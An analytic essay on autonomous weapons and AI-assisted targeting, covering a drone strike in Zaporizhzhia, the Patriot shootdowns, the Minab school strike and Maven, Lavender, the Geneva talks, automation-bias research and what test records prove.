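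Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the drone mistook people for a target, and its classifier may have worked perfectly. If the drone was already heading for a tank, it had labelled the tank correctly and then flew badly. The three people died because they were near the wall. As far as anyone has reported, the software looked for objects to attack and had no step that counted people nearby as a reason not to attack.

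A more capable drone might still have killed them. If it had cleared the building and struck a propane tank, the explosion could have been larger. People also made the worst decision, which was to send the drone to a petrol station in a city. Ukrainian air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been trying out these drones on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and on military recruitment centres, for reasons that aren't clear. Hitting the wall was a failure for whoever launched the drone, but they may not have seen the deaths as one.

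### How far to trust the account

Nearly everything known about the strike comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian commanders, forensic investigators and drone experts examined the debris and explained it to the New York Times. The many later articles, including *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), repeat the same report, so they don't independently confirm it.

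*NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site Meduza, sets out the evidence for autonomy. The drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. One was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said it held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the drone would attack.

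The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone by radio, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The computer is stronger evidence. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it was a Jetson Orin, but the same module could have handled only the navigation. The code would show whether the drone recognised propane tanks or flew to a point on a map, but no outside expert seems to have examined it in public.

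Reporters also saw different drones from the one that killed three people. Ukrainian officials showed the New York Times two unexploded drones, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal one doesn't appear in the article. Kramer writes that the investigators analysed debris from this attack and others, while The Insider refers to modules from other drones.

It is very likely that a Russian drone killed these three people and that it had no pilot in its last minutes. Software was probably choosing the final target. Kramer says only that the object the drone had chosen when it hit the wall was "most likely propane tanks", which is an inference from its training.

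### Earlier claims

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Each qualification matters because there are at least three earlier claims of autonomous attacks on people.

The oldest case is from Libya. In a report of March 2021, a UN panel of experts described fighting the year before, in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli chased Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that drones, among them the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the troops, and that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that the ones in Libya were in autonomous mode at the time, though newspapers reported this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. "Remotely engaged" could well mean that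 a person was steering. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone can't attack until an operator presses a button. The case shows little more than that a weapon advertised as autonomous was on a battlefield.

The second claim is about a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. It became public on June 10, 2026, when New Scientist published an interview, which the Oxford Internet Institute lists as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The source, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that ten quadcopters cut their communication links, searched an area with their onboard software and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the attacks. He called this setting "Terminator mode". "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according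 to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers two years*.

Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine officially has no such weapons in service and prohibits using AI in the final stage of an interception. Kokhanovskyy was in a position to know, but he sells drone technology and had a reason to make it sound effective. His account is worth taking seriously but is not enough to prove what happened. If it is accurate, the drones attacked whatever was in the area and hardly distinguished between people, so a medic or a wounded man could have been safe only by being somewhere else.

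The third is a Russian drone called the V2U. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, draws on a Ukrainian news report that these drones choose their own targets and have attacked crowds at a market. If that unverified report is true, such a weapon had already harmed civilians before Zaporizhzhia.

Small Wars Journal warns that attacks like these will be easy to deny, because a drone without a data link leaves no video feed or operator's log. That is a fair concern for the drones that explode, but the unexploded ones in Zaporizhzhia left a list of what they were built to attack, which a piloted drone does not leave.

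### What a camera cannot show

The laws of war protect many people and things that look much like lawful targets. In the tank example, the classifier misidentified a vehicle. But a classifier can also identify a vehicle correctly and still lack the fact that determines whether attacking it is lawful.

A soldier who clearly shows that he wants to surrender is no longer a lawful target. He might raise his hands, wave a shirt, or drop his rifle and stand still. Developers could train a classifier to detect raised hands, but a man throwing a grenade also raises an arm, and a soldier who learned that the gesture stopped drones might fake it. A drone pilot who is unsure can hover and wait. In Ukraine, soldiers have surrendered to piloted drones, whose operators then led them across the lines. An autonomous drone equipped with only a warhead and a target classifier has no way to accept a surrender,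 even if it detects one.

The law also protects soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight. A thermal camera overhead shows a man lying still as a warm shape, whether he is unconscious, asleep, hiding or aiming a weapon.

Whether someone is a civilian depends more on conduct than on appearance. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard against thieves, and a fighter may wear jeans. Telling them apart requires knowing what each did an hour ago or is about to do, which an image doesn't show. Objects pose the same problem, since a lorry full of shells looks the same as one full of flour.

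Protected emblems, such as the red cross on an ambulance, ought to be the easy case, because their whole purpose is to be recognisable. But the drone has to be close enough. Suppose its camera has a 60-degree field of view and 1,920 pixels across. At 500 metres,

width of the view = 2 × 500 × tan 30° ≈ 577 metres

width of one pixel = 577 / 1,920 ≈ 0.3 metres

A cross one metre wide therefore covers about three pixels, too few to recognise it reliably. At 100 metres it covers about 17, which may be enough if the cross is clean and faces the camera. A drone diving at 25 metres per second then has four seconds to identify the cross and break off. A medic's armband stays too blurred to recognise until almost the end of the dive.

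Harm to bystanders is a separate problem, because it arises even when the target is lawful. An attack is illegal if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Engineers could add a crude version of this test, such as a rule that the drone turns away when it detects anyone within 30 metres of the target. This would add little to the drone's cost and would probably save lives. But it would not cover people indoors, and the full test also requires judging the military advantage, which depends on a commander's plans and isn't visible from the air.

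Humans share these limits. A pilot watching a grainy video can't see through a roof either. But unlike a machine, she can know things that aren't in the video, such as that a village was evacuated yesterday, and can decide not to attack because something seems odd.

### Are machines more careful than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually behave better in battle than people. A robot isn't afraid, so it can hold its fire until its target is confirmed, even if it may be destroyed while waiting. It also doesn't take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin pointed to a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property without need.

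A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone pilots had deliberately hunted civilians in and around Kherson, Ukraine. The pilots had live video and full control of the drones, but having a human in the loop did not protect the civilians. An autonomous drone with a narrow target profile might have killed fewer people there, but the same commanders could equally have set it to target any person.

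Some experts, whom Kramer quotes in general terms, go further and think the law should one day require AI in weapons. Unlike an artillery shell, a drone with a classifier can check what is below it before it strikes. This argument is strong when the alternative is a shell or an unguided bomb, but weaker when the alternative is a pilot with a good view, which is what the drone in Zaporizhzhia replaced.

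Few measurements bear on this. Bondar estimated in a CSIS study of March 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the share of Ukrainian attack drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. A drone that hits what its pilot chose is less likely to hit something else, but better guidance doesn't show that software can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. In the old figures for Project Maven, soldiers were much better at recognition than the software. Nobody seems to have published a fair test, which would give pilots and classifiers the same footage, with civilians in it, and count how often each would have attacked the wrong thing.

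Even if autonomous drones killed fewer civilians per strike, total civilian deaths could rise, because armies might strike more often. If the drones halved the deaths per strike but were so cheap and needed so few pilots that an army made ten times as many strikes, five times as many civilians would die. Kramer notes that pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine and that these drones need none. This gives armies a good reason to want them, and it is also a reason to expect more strikes.

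### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The rule also applies as customary law to states that never joined the treaty. It is straightforward to follow when a missile is aimed at a particular bunker, because the officers can check the bunker before they fire.

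It is less clear what operators should check if the weapon will find its own targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds that the operator has to complete the verification before launch. Sari thinks this can't work. He divides the duty to verify into four elements: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is a military objective in law, and establishing which particular person or object is under attack. The last element means that the duty applies to a specific tank, for example, rather than to tanks in general. That tank is still unknown when the operator launches the weapon, so the duty continues until the weapon has found it.

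The operator of a drone that hunts for tanks can do some of this work in advance. She can study the area, find out how often the classifier is wrong there, and settle the legal question for the whole category, since an enemy tank is nearly always a military objective. The machine then has to identify the individual tank and judge whether its own picture is good enough to rely on. The second task is harder. Sari observes that armies have found it difficult to automate judgements about the quality of intelligence, and a classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute for them, as a softmax score of 93.6 per cent for a combine harvester shows.

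The division doesn't work for lorries, because a lorry may or may not be a military objective. Each lorry has to be assessed individually, and after launch only the machine is there to do it. Sari's reading is therefore hard to reconcile with another ICRC position, that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. The two are compatible only if operators restrict themselves to categories and places in which every match is a lawful target, such as missiles approaching a ship. Armies used such weapons in roughly this way for the weapons' first forty years.

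The same timing problem affects bystanders. Sari points out that officers can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage until they know what the target is. If the drone chooses the target in flight, they can't finish weighing the two at launch either. The drone then has to do it, or nobody does, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no means of doing it.

What is feasible depends partly on which weapon an army decides to buy. Some lawyers may argue that an operator has met her duty if she has done everything feasible before launch, but she could also have chosen a drone with a radio link, or not to launch.

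### Who is responsible

According to one view, autonomous weapons do not change who is responsible. A commander answers for the weapons he uses, whether they are mortars or drones, and an officer who sends a drone into a city without knowing what it will hit breaks the law by launching it. Small Wars Journal starts from the same position, then discusses whether the blame might instead belong to the engineers, the manufacturer or the state.

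Critics such as Human Rights Watch see a gap in criminal responsibility, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires that someone intentionally directed the attack at them. Suppose an officer orders a drone to find military lorries, and it destroys a civilian bus. Neither the officer nor the engineers knew about the bus or wanted it hit, and the machine has no intentions that a court could examine. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but if the drone can't commit a crime, there is none to prevent.

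The size of this gap depends largely on what the officer knew about the error rate. If tests had shown him the first set of figures in the tank example, in which two out of three candidates are the wrong vehicle, he could hardly call the strike on the bus an accident. If the drone had made one mistake in a thousand trials under similar conditions, he would have a good case that nobody committed a crime, just as when a well-maintained shell falls short. The difficult cases are those where the error rate was between these two, and those where nobody measured it, because the officer can then plead ignorance. A duty to test before use would close much of the gap without any new theory of guilt.

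States are less able to use this defence. A state must pay compensation for violations by its armed forces, even without proof that an individual intended them. In practice, victims rarely receive anything during a war.

The Zaporizhzhia attack is a poor example of missing intent, though it is often used as one, because the operators chose the target. They chose a petrol station, which is a civilian object unless the enemy is using it for military purposes. If the enemy was not, the unlawful choice came before launch, and a court could look for the people who made it.

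### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Zaporizhzhia deaths made those discussions more urgent. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, expressed deep concern about the deaths, according to OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), and calls for a ban followed.

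The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 and gave their group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument, the legal news site Jurist reports. They put off deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is done. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus among 128 states, so a few could block a mandate to negotiate one.

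The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. China's position is less clear, because its 2018 paper for the same talks defined the weapons so narrowly that one would qualify only if it could not be stopped after launch and also kept learning by itself. A ban using that definition would not cover the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which nobody could recall but which, as far as is known, had finished learning before it took off.

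Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it and repeated its demand for binding rules. Both reactions are understandable, since an agreed text would be more than the talks have produced so far, but these weapons are developing so fast that two more years is a long time. Ukraine has supported UN resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force, but its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the country is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, according to Meduza.

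Any agreement will also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that follows a pilot's choice may need only a software update to make its own, on a computer that students buy for robotics projects. Small Wars Journal therefore recommends international standards for testing and accountability instead of a total ban, because it expects some states to ignore a ban, but they could ignore standards just as easily. A rule on observable conduct, such as no unpiloted attacks in cities, would be easier to enforce after an attack because investigators can examine the wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia.

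## Human supervisors and why they miss machine errors

Most gun detectors and targeting programs have a person who approves the machine's output or can stop it. These people let many errors through, even when they are well trained and could check the evidence. Armies and vendors often present this human check as the main safeguard, but they rarely publish how many errors it catches.

### What a supervisor needs

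To catch an error, a supervisor needs time to look, information that doesn't come from the machine, and the authority to refuse. Roughly,

share of errors caught = chance of looking properly × chance that the evidence reveals the error × chance of acting on it

Suppose a guard has time to study 90 per cent of a gun detector's alerts, can spot 80 per cent of its errors from the pictures, and can overrule it 95 per cent of the time. She then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68 per cent of the errors. If she sees only the word "gun", the second factor might fall to 10 per cent, and however careful she is, she would catch only about 9 per cent of the errors.

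Supervisors need time to understand the machine as well as to check it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that suggests landing orders to an air traffic controller. If its suggestions take too long to understand, the controller may start to ignore them all, or may accept them without understanding them. The paper proposes a way to find such problems during design but does not measure how well it works.

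People easily overestimate how much independent information a second check adds. The line-up that followed Robert Williams's face match in Detroit added little, and a second officer who reads the same database entry as the first also adds little.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow bad advice despite evidence against it.

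For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft. The students had to keep it on course while watching a set of gauges and responding when a reading went out of range. Half of them also had a computer that announced these events and recommended what to do. The gauges were always right, and the students knew that the computer was very reliable but not perfect.

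The computer failed to announce six events. Students without the computer responded to 97 per cent of those events, and students with it responded to 59 per cent. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. Watching the gauges less is partly a sensible use of attention when a helper is nearly always right, but it makes people worst at noticing the helper's failures, which they are there to catch.

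Wrong suggestions from a machine can mislead even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent.

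In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first judgement, might then receive a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Overreliance appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves, and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent also mattered. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a trained crew. Still, the pattern suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make officers trust it too much.

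### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies whatever its radar detects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system misclassified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed the missile coming straight at them. The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad and not specific to the threat from Iraq, so a descending jet could meet them.

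The crew then sent the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer came, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. A real missile wouldn't have answered either, so the lack of a reply didn't expose the software's mistake. The crew couldn't easily consult anyone else because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

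The board found that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the software, but not to spot false alarms. It also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar has a strong reason not to wait.

After this, commanders ordered Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby so that the software could not fire by itself. On April 2, a battery near Karbala detected a ballistic missile that didn't exist, possibly because several Patriot radars were interfering with each other. A crew has only seconds to respond to a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes what followed. An officer at battalion headquarters told the crew to bring the launchers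 to "ready" as a precaution, but did not order them to fire. The system was still in automatic firing mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. It hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In the first case, people made the decision on bad information. In the second, at Karbala, they thought the decision was still theirs, but the system was set to fire automatically. Better judgement would not have helped much there, because nobody knew that a decision to fire was being made.

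The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust it, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack. Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles that the Patriots engaged, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 5,000 for a missile, there would have been

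41,000 / 5,000 ≈ 8 false missiles

to go with nine real ones. Not every flight passed a Patriot, so this is only an illustration, but the base-rate problem is the same as with the gun detector at the station. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

Not every such disaster is a case of automation bias. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives automation bias as a primary cause, because the ship's combat system had marked the airliner as a fighter. But the Navy's investigation found that crew members reported the aircraft descending towards them while the system's recorded data showed it climbing. They had accepted the system's wrong label and disregarded its correct measurements, probably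 because they expected an attack.

### The school in Minab

The Patriot crews had a minute or less to act, but people had about ten years to prevent the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school during lessons on the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. The building had once belonged to the Iranian Revolutionary Guards' naval base next door. According to Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, it was fenced off from the base and given three public entrances between 2013 and 2016. The school also had a painted sports field and blue and pink walls, all visible in satellite pictures. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used that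 listing to create the strike coordinates.

In 2019 an analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

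The target-preparation software contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen writes in a CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If these anonymous sources are right, the commanders had the authority to stop the strike and had been warned to recheck the intelligence.

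The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built on the work of Project Maven, was the main targeting software in this campaign. It shows satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen. It can also suggest targets, rank them and match them with weapons, which cuts planning from hours or days to minutes, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

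A half-hour check of each of the first 1,000 targets would take

1,000 × 0.5 = 500 hours

or 50 reviewers working ten hours each. For a large military this is affordable. Reviewers could also have spread the work over the preceding weeks, because buildings don't move.

### The dispute over the cause

The first accounts blamed people and stale data. In March, anonymous sources told the Washington Post, in a story reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that an intelligence error probably caused the strike. A week later, Albergotti's sources said that the base would have been a deliberate target that people had listed long before the war. They described AI as mostly a tool for finding unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that software might have prevented the strike, since comparing old and new satellite images, or a simple internet search, would have revealed the school. In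 April, Crootof blamed the Pentagon's target selection process, whether or not AI was part of it.

In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review of the strike on a school in Iran. Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary, lists outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI as causes. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staffing cuts. His headline overstates the finding, because AI was one of several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus replied in October that he believed a person had made the final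 decision.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An outdated "naval base" label could have entered Maven and led it to rank the site highly, and an officer could have approved the site because it came from Maven. In that case, the error would have begun with the outdated record and gone unnoticed because of overreliance on Maven. Petraeus may well be right that a person signed off, but what that person had checked matters more.

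It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. It could have, since the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 with no AI involved, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. Maven's most likely contribution was to raise the number of targets and make each one look better supported than it was. Some evidence suggests that users check its conclusions quickly. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, quotes an officer who described approving them with "Accept. Accept. Accept."

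*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' view that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may not be able to keep up. If so, Maven did not malfunction in the narrow sense. This was a failure of assurance that began with bad data. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made a similar point about speed at a hearing in Washington in September.

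All of this rests on anonymous officials and a review that outsiders can't read. Cohen reported that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence analysis that normally follows such a strike. A US official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace that analysis.

The death toll is also uncertain. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157, and Just Security reported at least 165. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and Iranian state media later reported 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. The sources also differ on how many adults died, since Bloomberg's figures allow for about 30 and state media counted 14.

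### What the US military changed

*U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), which also relies on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. Planners use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing old targets before a strike.

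These changes address the right weakness, because they give the reviewer evidence from outside the target database. But Maven still can't correct that database. A flag also helps only if commanders act on it, and Cohen's sources say commanders bypassed the last set of warnings.

The Pentagon now has fewer people to do the checking. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works on preventing civilian casualties, shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, The Intercept (2026) reported. The center is developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. This might help the remaining staff get through more cases, but they would also have to supervise the assistant.

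### Strikes in Somalia after Maven

Minab is one case. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, looked for a pattern in Somalia, where American special forces received Maven's recognition software in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, published the study in November 2026 and found no evidence that the software reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts:

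| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The number of strikes explains much of the rise in deaths. Before Maven there were 25 / 64, or about 0.39, deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed

153 × 25 / 64 ≈ 60 people

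About 35 of the 54 additional deaths, or nearly two-thirds, come from the larger number of strikes. The other 19 come from a rise in deaths per strike, to about 0.52. That rise is weak evidence of a real change, because a few strikes that kill many people can move the average. With so few strikes, the difference between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would also arise by chance about one time in four.

Maven could itself have caused the increase in strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But looser rules are another good explanation. In March 2017 the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians, and lower-ranking officers could approve attacks. This happened about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period covers strikes made under both strict and loose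 rules. A fairer test would compare only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived, although it would include even fewer strikes.

A large early effect is also unlikely, because the operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first. They later found it helpful at times, but more than half of its detections were still wrong, according to Kraus.

The title of the version that ran in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), is accurate about the timing, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise. The data can't show whether it did, because the Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used AI. The counts are minimums, and official denials are a poor guide to the true number. After a strike near El Buur in April 2018, the US command for Africa said it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year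 later it admitted to killing a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). The study is stronger evidence against the opposite claim, that AI has made strikes more precise, because the counts show no sign of improvement.

One strike in Syria has a clearer link to Maven. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

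Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The detection did not show who was inside, and the commander had to judge that in the middle of a raid. If Barakat's account is true, better recognition software made the attack possible, because nobody would have seen the vehicle without it. People who count only a detector's mistakes would record this case as a success.

### Lavender

The most detailed claims about how briefly people check a machine come from Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a program that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

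According to these sources, officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved it for general use. If the other 10 per cent held for the whole list, it would include

37,000 × 0.1 = 3,700 people

whom the program had marked wrongly. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

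Checking that a target is a man catches an error only if the program has picked a woman. A man who shares a militant's name, or who now uses a militant's old phone, would pass this check. The reviewer had authority and a little time, but almost no information about the likely mistakes, so review would have lowered the error rate only slightly.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The military and the six sources agree that the program exists but disagree about what officers did with its output. The six sources' consistent accounts deserve a good deal of weight, but no outsider has examined the program or the sample behind the 90 per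 cent figure.

### Reviews that catch more errors

Researchers have tested several ways to help people catch a machine's mistakes, mostly outside the military. One that works is holding reviewers accountable for accuracy. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. An officer whose superiors count only how many targets he approves has an incentive to approve targets rather than check them.

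In another experiment, the same group tested a popular remedy, adding a second person, and found that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss what the computer missed and to follow its bad advice. Training that explained automation bias made people less likely to follow bad advice, but no less likely to miss what the computer missed. The EU's AI Act generally requires two people to separately verify a match from remote face recognition before anyone acts on it. Checking separately may work better than checking side by side, though the experiment didn't test that.

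Another approach is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation did, but people liked them least. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI, even when it was right.

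Whether that trade is worth making depends on how often the machine errs. Suppose reviewers normally follow 60 per cent of its wrong answers and reject 2 per cent of its right ones. Deciding first changes these figures to 40 and 4 per cent. If the machine is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the share of wrong final decisions falls:

before = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 13.6 per cent

after = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 11.2 per cent

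If the system is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, the share of wrong final decisions rises from 4.9 to 5.8 per cent, because reviewers now overrule more good answers than bad ones. Accepting this could still be right for air strikes, where approving an attack on a school does far more harm than delaying one on a real base.

People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 by having people search pictures for a particular kind of object. People missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find more of the rare ones afterwards. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners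 check.

Planted errors can also measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. A targeting staff could mix 200 known errors, such as schools still labelled as military sites, into an exercise and count how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 150, their catch rate is 75 per cent. Repeating the exercise at twice the pace would show how much that rate depends on time. No army seems to have published such a figure for Maven, Lavender or the Patriot.

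## Testing, and limits enforced while the system runs

Human supervisors miss many errors, so engineers try to find them before a system goes into use and build in automatic limits that hold when nobody is watching. Both work well for some narrow systems, but a clean test record is weaker evidence than people tend to assume, and an automatic limit prevents only the harms that somebody thought to describe.

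### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a delivery drone makes 3,000 test landings without a failure. If every landing has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, then

probability of no failures in n landings = (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 in 1,000 and n at 3,000, this comes to about 5 per cent. A drone that failed once in 1,000 landings would therefore pass the test only one time in 20, and a worse drone would pass even less often. Engineers say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. For other numbers of trials, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small,

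highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

If a system completes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 test landings without a failure, a company that makes 10,000 deliveries a day could therefore still have nearly ten failures a day. A single failure in those 3,000 landings would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 630.

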